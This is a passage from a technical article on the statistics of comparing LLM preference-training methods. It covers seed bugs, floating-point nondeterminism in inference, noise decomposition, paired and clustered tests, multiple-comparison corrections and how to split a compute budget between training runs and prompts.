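The cause was the component that shuffles the data. Training often runs on several processors, each of which needs a different share of the examples, so all of them must start from the same shuffled list. The software library PyTorch provides a tool for this called DistributedSampler, which has its own seed. That seed is 0 unless the programmer sets another. Li's code never set one, so every run went through the data in the same order. Li was adjusting all the weights of an existing model, without adding new ones, so nothing else could vary and the three runs made identical updates. Li calls this a bug in the sampler, but the mistake was in Li's code, which left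 the sampler's seed at its default.

Li then passed the seed to the sampler and trained five methods again.

| Method | Before the fix, every seed | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66% | 53.90% | 55.19% | 53.98% | 54.36% | 0.59 |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.54% | 52.16% | 52.01% | 52.24% | 0.22 |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.33% | 53.22% | 48.90% | 51.15% | 1.77 |
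| DPO | 51.18% | 49.58% | 49.43% | 48.22% | 49.08% | 0.61 |
| SimPO | 43.44% | 36.85% | 38.06% | 41.09% | 38.67% | 1.78 |

The order of the methods didn't change, but the old DPO and SimPO scores are higher than any of their new ones, so the one data order that Li had been repeating was a lucky one for both. The old results were also misleading about precision. KTO led DPO by 0.53 points, or seven questions out of 1,319, and with a standard deviation of zero that lead would have looked perfectly reproducible. In the corrected runs, it ranges from 0.68 to 3.79 points. (Li's standard deviations divide by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one less, which raises DPO's from 0.61 to 0.75.)

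Giving two methods the same training seed would cancel part of the noise in comparing them if some data orders worked well for every method. The table shows no sign of this. Between seeds 123 and 456, KTO's score fell by 4.3 points and SimPO's rose by 3.0, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

Some of Li's other results suggest that the seed problem went further. At 7 billion parameters, Li trained adapters, which normally start from random values, but different seeds still gave identical scores, so the seed apparently didn't affect those values either. At 3 billion parameters, the DPO and SimPO runs with seed 42 scored exactly the same before and after the fix, although the data order should have changed. In the comparison of DPO with 19 variants, 12 of the 20 methods each had the same final training loss under all five seeds, but their accuracies varied across seeds, which Li doesn't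 explain.

### Seeds that work only in part

A seed that controls only some of the random draws is harder to notice, because the scores still vary. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a model that handles images and text with seeds 1, 2 and 3. The seeds set the starting weights and dropout, but a configuration error meant they did not control the data shuffle, so all three runs went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order. On BLINK, a test of visual reasoning, the runs scored 38.6%, 38.1% and 39.1%, which looks like ordinary variation between seeds.

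Liu and Wu disclosed the error and gave the fix, a single line that seeds all the relevant generators just before training starts. They hadn't yet repeated the runs. They treat their standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation, which they expect to be modestly larger.

A measurement from pretraining supports that expectation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch, five per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when they varied both the starting weights and the data order, 0.0076 with only the weights varied, and 0.0072 with only the order varied. If the two sources contributed independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. The measured figure is probably smaller because training magnifies any early difference, so either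 source alone is enough to make the runs differ nearly as much as they ever will.

By these numbers, Liu and Wu's standard deviations would be only about a tenth too small. But a standard deviation from five runs is very uncertain. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, which includes 0.0105. Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining because most or all of the weights start from the same values in every run.

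A result in the same paper hints that data order could matter more for the discrepancy between two policies than for their average scores. Combining the predictions of several models helped more when the models had different data orders than when they had different starting weights. Combining models helps most when they make different errors, so data order probably changed more of the individual predictions than starting weights did.

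### Checking that a seed takes effect

Three short training runs, two with seed 1 and one with seed 2, are enough to catch both kinds of failure. For each run, the researcher records which examples are in the first few batches, a checksum of any new weights before training, and the loss after about 20 updates. All of these should match between the two runs with seed 1 and differ between seeds 1 and 2. The batches and the weights have to be checked separately, because the loss will differ even if the seed affects only one of them.

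With DPO, the loss at the first update can't be used for this, because it is always ln 2 regardless of data order.

Final scores are weak evidence too. Among Li's smallest models, DPO and supervised fine-tuning both scored 33.97%, even though they train on different objectives. Liu and Wu's scores differed between seeds even though the data order stayed the same.

Test answers need a similar check. At a temperature above 0, running a prompt twice with the same seed should give the same answer, and changing the seed should usually give a different one. If the same seed gives two different answers, or if the two training runs with seed 1 diverge, the cause may be a random number generator that was not seeded, or rounding.

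### How rounding changes a greedy answer

Even with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, a policy often gives different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers round the result of every addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers, and that order can change between runs.

Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,238.

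- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding 4 again gives 1,230.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Language models usually run in BF16, a number format that rounds coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a total of exactly 1. FP16 uses the same amount of memory as BF16 but keeps three more binary digits. FP32 uses twice as much memory, keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, and gives the same total in both orders here.

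A model adds up thousands of numbers at each step, and the size of the batch can change how the program groups them. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up the numbers for a different prompt. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one prompt's sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. Anyone who sends a prompt to a shared server can't control the batch size, because the batch also includes other people's prompts.

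*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives this explanation. A more common one is that cores finish in an unpredictable order, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel work. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication, even over 1,000 runs. The calculations that produce an answer are repeatable as long as the whole batch is the same.

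Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the most probable token leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. The two answers were identical up to that word, but each run then continued from a different text.

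Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. After that, 992 of the answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

### How much scores can move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They repeated this in all three number formats. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on two mathematics tests across the 12 settings.

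| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

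AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three of them. The two DeepSeek models also reason at length before answering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and longer texts have more near-ties. On MATH500, the first model's answers differed between settings on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The instruction-tuned models in the last two columns are more like the policies in most preference comparisons. Their accuracy on MATH500 varied by a little under a point in BF16. If the errors of two such policies are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so a one-point lead in a single greedy run could easily be due to the batch size. Running both policies on the same hardware with the same batch size makes the comparison easier to repeat, but it doesn't cancel the rounding errors,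 because each policy has near-ties in different places.

The number format alone can change answers, even when the batch and hardware are fixed. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in BF16 and FP16 with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and test, 49% to 100% of prompts got different answers in the two formats. In their checks, repeated runs within one format were identical, so variation between runs does not explain the differences.

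The chosen token changes if the rounding errors in the top two logits differ by more than the gap between them. In TinyLlama, the smallest model, the error in a logit was typically about 0.026, so a change typically requires a gap of around 0.04 or less, which is like a choice between probabilities of 51% and 49%. Where TinyLlama's answers first diverged, the median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases it was exactly zero in BF16. Exact ties are common because BF16 is so coarse. Between 16 and 32, for instance, it can store only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.02 and 19.97 both become 20.

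A model's text can differ between formats while its score stays similar. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems, but its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. On 100 school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but it was right in only one format on 19 of them, nine in BF16 and ten in FP16.

If each of those 19 problems was equally likely to change in either direction, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the close match was partly luck. With 800 problems and the same share of changes, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 points. The share varies a lot, and was only 2% for Llama-3.2-3B, a more accurate model that Du and colleagues tested with its usual chat formatting. These studies didn't measure win rates on chat prompts, where changes in wording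 might affect a judge's verdict even if they wouldn't affect scoring against an answer key.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Programmers can prevent batch effects by making the program add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor) for the three operations that involve long sums. To add up 1,000 items, an ordinary attention kernel might use four groups of 250 for one batch and a different number of groups for another. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, leaving 232 items in the last group.

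With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

LMSYS built the kernels into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34% for two of the three attention programs it tested. The third was 45% to 55% slower. In 50 trials of one prompt with varying batch sizes, the normal mode produced three or four different texts, depending on the attention program, and the deterministic mode produced one. At the time, the deterministic mode didn't work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

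Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of processor or with a different software version. FP32 also reduces the differences caused by those changes, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and its answers differed between settings on fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 problems. Du and colleagues recalculate only the model's final step in FP32, and only when the top two tokens are almost tied. For TinyLlama, this raised the share of school mathematics problems with identical answers in BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

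Determinism is rarely worth a third more computing time when the goal is to decide which policy is better. It would produce the same one of the 80 answers about Feynman every time, but wouldn't make that answer more representative. The extra time could instead be used to test more prompts or sample more answers. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend averaging several sampled runs when researchers have the computing resources, and using FP32 when they report a single greedy run. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

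The case for deterministic sampling is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on answers it has just sampled. One different token can change the answer's reward and every later update, so two runs with identical seeds can end with different policies. Repeating a run exactly also requires deterministic training, because some of the operations that update the weights add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. After LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training program, made both sampling and training deterministic, two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical training curves.

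### Rounding in the scores of stored answers

Rounding affects the log-probabilities of stored answers less than it affects generated text. The tokens are fixed, so a near-tie between two tokens can't change the text that follows. Each token's log-probability is slightly off, and these errors add up over the answer.

None of these studies measured the total for stored answers, but two of their figures give a rough idea of the error per token. The typical logit error between BF16 and FP16 was 0.026. Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities that its training and sampling software computed for the same policy, and the divergence was usually about 0.001. For small differences, this divergence is about half the average squared difference in log-probability, so 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.045 per token.

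If two answers have 300 tokens each and an error of 0.03 per token, independent errors would give each total a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the preference gap a standard deviation of about 0.7. Systematic errors would add up faster. But tokens that the policy is almost certain of contribute very little error, so the true figure could be well below 0.7.

An error of that size would rarely change ranking accuracy, because few pairs of long answers have a gap that close to zero. It matters more for a discrepancy, which averages absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With an error standard deviation of 0.7, scoring the same policy once in BF16 and once in FP16 would give a discrepancy of nearly 0.6.

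Adding up the log-probabilities in BF16 can make the error much larger. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. If the preferred answer's total is −300.9 and the rejected answer's is −299.2, both round to −300. The gap changes from −1.7 to zero, so a ranking accuracy that counts ties as correct counts this pair as correct.

Scoring a stored answer takes a single pass through the model, so FP32 is more practical for scoring than for generating new answers. Researchers who have to use BF16 for the model can still do the final additions in FP32. They can also measure the remaining error by scoring one policy twice with different batch sizes and calculating the discrepancy between the two sets of scores. If this discrepancy isn't far below the retraining floor, part of the floor is rounding error.

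## How many examples, generated answers and training runs does a comparison need?

A comparison's result can be due to chance even if it can be reproduced exactly. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much the difference between two policies would change with other examples, sampled answers and training runs. Adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of another, and training runs are usually the scarcest because they cost the most.

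### The variance of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the examples in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. On each prompt, a policy has an expected score, which is the average it would get over many sampled answers. Its score on a single answer is the expected score plus or minus some luck. When we subtract one policy's score from another's, both the expected scores and the luck contribute to the variance of the result:

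- D is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the difference between the two expected scores. This is the data noise.
- G is the variance from answer to answer on the same prompt, added up over the two policies. This is the generation noise.

Averaging over n independent examples divides both D and G by n. Sampling K answers to each prompt further divides G by K but doesn't change D, because extra answers don't make the prompts more representative.

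Miller's formula stops there because it compares two fixed models. A comparison of training methods needs a third term. If a training run happens to turn out well, the policy is better on the whole supply of prompts, so its luck stays the same however many examples the test contains. Let T be the variance from one run to another, added up over the two methods. With R runs of each method,

variance of the difference = D/n + G/(nK) + T/R.

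Here K is the total number of answers a method gives to a prompt across all runs. The standard error is the square root of the variance. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

For example, suppose each policy's chance of answering a right-or-wrong question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the two policies' chances have a correlation of 0.5, D is 1/12 and G is 1/3. If the scores of each method's training runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, T is 0.00125.

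| Examples | Runs per method | Answers per prompt, per method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |

With one run per method, the standard error is at least 3.5 points however many examples are used, so a lead of less than about 7 points would not be convincing. Five runs on the original 500 examples give a much smaller standard error than one run on 5,000.

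For scores on stored answers, G is zero, and for a choice between two finished models, T is zero.

### Comparing the policies example by example

Two policies are usually evaluated on the same examples. Both score higher on easy examples than on hard ones, so subtracting one policy's score from the other's on each example removes much of the data noise. An unpaired test, which treats the two overall scores as if they came from separate sets of examples, leaves that noise in.

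Suppose two policies have ranking accuracies near 60% on 512 preference examples and rank only 15 of the examples differently. Only those 15 affect the difference in the number of correct rankings, each by +1 or −1. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √15/512, or 0.76 points, so a lead of about 1.5 points is significant. An unpaired test, which uses only the two accuracies, has a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 512), or 3.1 points, and requires a lead of about 6 points. With 15 disagreements the lead can't exceed 2.9 points, so the unpaired test couldn't detect a difference between these policies.

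Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from two published accuracies. They also need r, the correlation between the policies' scores on the same examples:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

In the example, r is 0.94, but the unpaired test assumes it is zero. Miller recommends publishing r along with the paired difference and its standard error.

With only 15 disagreements, the normal approximation behind the 1.96 threshold is rough, so an exact sign test is safer. Its p-value is the probability that 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did, in either direction.

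| Split of the 15 pairs | Lead (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 11 to 4 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 12 to 3 | 1.8 | 0.035 |
| 13 to 2 | 2.1 | 0.007 |

In practice, the lead therefore has to reach 1.8 points. With five or fewer disagreements, the result isn't significant even if one model wins them all. For larger counts, Wang shows that the sign test, the variance of the per-example differences and the bootstrap (recalculating the result on many random redraws of the examples) give practically the same answer.

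A win rate is already a paired measure, because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. Without ties, the variance of one verdict is about 0.25. The table shows how many prompts a comparison of two finished policies needs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 785 |
| 60% | 200 |

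The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval are therefore enough to detect a true win rate of 55% reliably, but not one of 52%.

### Several examples from one prompt

These calculations assume that the examples are independent, which they aren't if several pairs share a prompt. A policy that misunderstands the prompt will probably do badly on all of them. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. The researcher subtracts the average difference from each example's difference, adds up the results within each prompt to get S_c, and calculates

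SE = (1/n) √(Σ S_c²),

where n is still the number of examples and the sum runs over prompts.

Accounting for groups of related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with such groups. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were nearly equal.

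UltraFeedback allows up to six pairs per prompt. If the differences between the policies have a correlation of 0.5 between any two pairs from the same prompt, six pairs provide about as much information as 1.7 independent pairs, and a standard error that treats them as independent is too small by almost half. Using one pair per prompt, as Tamine and colleagues did, avoids the problem. A researcher who wants to use all the pairs in a sign test should first decide which policy did better on each prompt, then count prompts instead of pairs.

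### Measurements of data noise and generation noise

Miller recommended sampling several answers per prompt but didn't measure how much this helps on real tests. Wang measured this with a method called all-pairs comparison. For each test, Wang collected many models' results on individual questions and calculated the paired noise for every pair of models except those in which one was clearly better. The published results cover more than 100,000 pairs.

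On most tests, the total standard error of the difference between two models was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For two unrelated models, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large. Readers can use the formula as a rule of thumb when a paper gives only accuracies and the number of questions. At 60% accuracy on 512 questions, it gives 2.2 points, so a lead of about 4 points is significant. The standard error is well below what the formula gives for policies as similar as the two that disagreed on 15 pairs.

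Wang's figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, show what pairing and averaging achieve together for a model with 50% accuracy.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging helps so much because generation noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from generation noise. In one pair of training experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, the ratio was about a sixth. The two models started from the same checkpoint, and similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Averaging scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two models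 from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

The balance between data noise and generation noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand short programs, generation noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller explains why with an example in which a policy's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the score on a single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 is generation noise. Under greedy decoding, the policy answers correctly whenever that chance is above one half and incorrectly otherwise. The variance is still 1/4, but it is all data noise, which averaging several answers to each question can't reduce. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

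To estimate D and G, researchers need the score of every answer. Many run the whole test a few times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores, which is a wasteful way to estimate noise. In Wang's simulation of five runs on a test of 100 coin-toss questions, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the scores on individual questions.

G is the average variance among a policy's answers to the same prompt, summed over the two policies. D is the variance across prompts of the averaged differences, minus G/K. Without that subtraction, generation noise left after averaging is counted as data noise. With five answers per question on MATH500, omitting it made the estimate of the paired data variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

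With enough averaging, very small differences also become statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 61% chance of success on every question and the other with a 60% chance. Enough sampled answers will show that the first is better, although few users would notice. The size of a difference should therefore appear next to its p-value.

Wang's finding that generation noise exceeds data noise comes entirely from tests that score answers as right or wrong. It may not hold for win rates on chat prompts, where a judge may react to small changes in wording but may also consistently prefer one policy's style. A pilot with four or five answers to each of 100 prompts would give a rough indication of which noise is larger for a particular judge.

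### How much do training runs vary?

The spread in test scores between runs is partly data noise, because two equally good runs can succeed on different examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, provide figures that separate this noise from the rest of the spread. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks.

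On BoolQ's 3,270 yes-or-no test questions, the five runs' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, although two runs typically gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. If the runs were equally good, and either run was equally likely to be right when two disagreed, the standard deviation would be about 0.28 points, so the runs show no sign of differing in overall quality.

RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 questions. The same calculation predicts 2.3 points for RTE, but the observed figure was 18.2. Some runs were much worse than others, and more questions would not have made the average of five runs more reliable.

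T in the formula includes only the differences in overall quality. For right-or-wrong scores, a researcher can estimate one method's contribution to T by subtracting q/(2n) from the observed variance between runs. Here q is the share of examples on which two runs differ.

Wang examined the same issue by applying the paired test to models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds had no effect beyond individual questions, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on a benchmark labelled "nq" and lower on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. A significant paired test can therefore correctly show that one policy is better than another even when both come from the same training method.

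Judged win rates can vary widely from run to run. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small models with online DPO, in which a judge labels new answers during training. They compared two ways of choosing which answers to label and measured each policy's win rate against the model before preference training. Their tables give 54 standard deviations, each from three seeds. The median is 2.7 points, but they range from 0.1 to 38.7, and seven are about 20 points or more.

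The largest spread between runs is for a Llama model with an average win rate of 73.7%. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce these figures. Oh and colleagues attribute such cases to collapsed runs, and give examples of a trained model answering questions with unrelated text. Researchers should list the individual results, because an average of 73.7% describes neither the successful runs nor the failed one.

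Even the median is large enough to matter. If each of two methods has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 3.8 points before we add data or generation noise.

An October 2026 study by Liu, Xu and colleagues, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, suggests that the variation also depends on the training method. They trained three models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in 11 proportions. They measured how often each model's answer matched the Democrats' on questions where the two groups' most common answers differ. The table shows the standard deviation of this rate across three seeds, in percentage points, combined over the 11 mixtures. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

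| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Liu and colleagues say DPO varied least on all three models, but on Qwen, running GRPO before DPO gave less variation. They suggest that GRPO can add variation because it samples answers during training. They were studying a tendency of models to exaggerate the majority opinion in their training data, and this effect appeared with all three seeds. It was large enough to detect despite this much variation, but a two-point difference between methods would not have been.

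The three Greek-reasoning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos differed by up to 7.7 points and had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In their August 2026 paper, they describe training variation as roughly twice as large as sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. The ±3.4 points must be roughly a 95% interval, because one standard error would be only about half as large. The standard deviation between runs is therefore about two and a half times the standard error from sampling.

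They also calculated that they would have needed about 11 runs per configuration for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. These numbers are very uncertain because, with only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three runs per configuration would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect, and at the upper end it would take about 400.

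Across the same three runs, the share of reasoning written in Greek was identical to two decimal places, while the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. The standard deviation of one score is therefore little help in estimating how much another score varies between runs, even for the same models.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's study ran each method with five seeds but also compared many methods, testing DPO against 19 variants on GSM8K. The table lists plain DPO and the six variants with the highest averages or the most extreme p-values for their difference from plain DPO.

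| Method | Average (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Two variants beat DPO at the usual 5% level, but 19 tests at that level would produce about one significant difference on average even if all 20 methods were equally good. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performs worse.

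The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false result among the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false results among those it accepts. With that share set at 5%, SimPO is still the only variant that passes. At 10%, ORPO, DPOP and AlphaPO also pass, and two of the four would count as improvements. All the tests use the same five DPO runs, so an unlucky set would make all 19 variants look better at once.

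The absence of a significant improvement is weak evidence that the variants are equivalent. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of at least one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. A standard approximation, found in teaching slides by EGAP, a network of social scientists, is

power = Φ(d√N/2 − 1.96),

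where d is the difference in standard deviations, N is the total number of runs in both groups and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d at 0.8 and N at 10, the power is 24%. Li's t-tests have to estimate the standard deviation from the runs themselves, which lowers it to about 20%. With the Bonferroni threshold, it is about 2%.

The next table shows how large a difference must be for a t-test at the uncorrected 5% level to have 80% power.

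| Runs per method | Difference, in standard deviations | Difference in points if the standard deviation is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

With five runs, a difference must be about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points, to reach the corrected threshold. ORPO's estimated advantage is 2.5 standard deviations. Even if that were its true advantage, the study would have missed it more than half the time. Without correction, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points, but the estimate is probably too high because it is the best of 19.

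The seed error in Li's code seems to have affected 12 of the 20 methods, so those methods may also have had fewer than five independent runs each. If all five seeds for a method produced the same training run, the t-tests treated repeated measurements of one policy as separate runs.

Li concludes that changing the loss function adds only about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. DPO is a reasonable default when nobody has shown that an alternative is better, but Li's study couldn't have detected a one-point difference, which would take about 80 runs per method given DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points.

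Large differences need far fewer runs. In Li's corrected runs with three seeds, SGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, averaged 58.00% and DPO averaged 49.08%. The standard deviations were less than one percentage point, so the difference is clear without an elaborate test.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Before training anything, researchers should decide what difference would matter to them and check whether they can afford to detect it. For two finished policies, the number of independent examples needed for 80% power is

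n = 7.85 × (D + G/K) / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller applies this formula to continuous scores without generation noise, from two models with a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that detecting three points takes 969 questions. The paper uses 1/9 for D, which seems to be a slip, because its own formula for the variance gives 1/12. The correct number is 727, but the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible.

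If new prompts are available and cost no more than extra answers, one answer to each of 2,000 prompts is better than four answers to each of 500. Both plans reduce generation noise equally, but the first has a quarter of the data noise of the second. Repeated sampling is useful when prompts are scarce, as in a fixed held-out set. In Miller's example of a single model, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

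A team comparing training methods mainly has to choose between more training runs and more prompts. Suppose the team has 105 hours of computing time per method, a training run takes 20 hours, and generating and judging 1,000 answers takes one hour. The model from each run answers each prompt once, and D, G and T have the same values as in the first table of this section.

| Runs per method | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
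|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 32,500 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Most of the time should go to training, with enough left to test each run on several thousand prompts. The best split depends on how long training and testing take and on T. A team can estimate T better by pooling the variation between runs within each of several similar methods than by relying on three runs of one method. Collapsed runs should be handled separately because a standard deviation doesn't describe them well.

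A study that compares many variants with one baseline should run the baseline more often than each variant, because the baseline appears in every comparison. Li spread 100 runs evenly over 20 methods. Running the baseline, DPO, 24 times and each variant four times would have kept the same total and made the variance of each difference from DPO about 27% lower, if all the methods varied equally between runs.

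Testing fewer variants helps more. A team can train every variant two or three times, pick the two or three most promising, and compare only those with the baseline, using new seeds and prompts. The first-stage runs shouldn't count in the final comparison, because luck helped those variants get chosen. With three finalists, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017 instead of 0.0026, and the team can use the training time saved on the other 16 variants for more runs of the finalists and the baseline.

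## How do averaging over seeds and reporting the largest pair change a discrepancy?

When two methods are equally good, the average lead of one over the other shrinks towards zero as researchers add training runs, because some runs favour one method and some the other. A discrepancy is a distance, so it is never negative, and discrepancies from different runs cannot cancel out. Two runs of the same method always lie some distance apart, and averaging many such distances does not bring the result closer to zero. Researchers therefore have to compare the discrepancy between methods with the distance between repeated runs of one method, and the comparison is fair only if they average, or pick the largest value, in the same way for both.

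### How Tamine and colleagues used the two distances

If G_j is one policy's preference gap on example j and G′_j is another's, the discrepancy over M examples is

d = (1/M) Σ |G_j − G′_j|.

The retraining floor is the average of d over all pairs of runs that differ only in their seed. Suppose three such runs have gaps of (4, −2), (5, −2) and (4, −5) on the same two examples. The values of d for the three pairs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, so the floor is 1.33.

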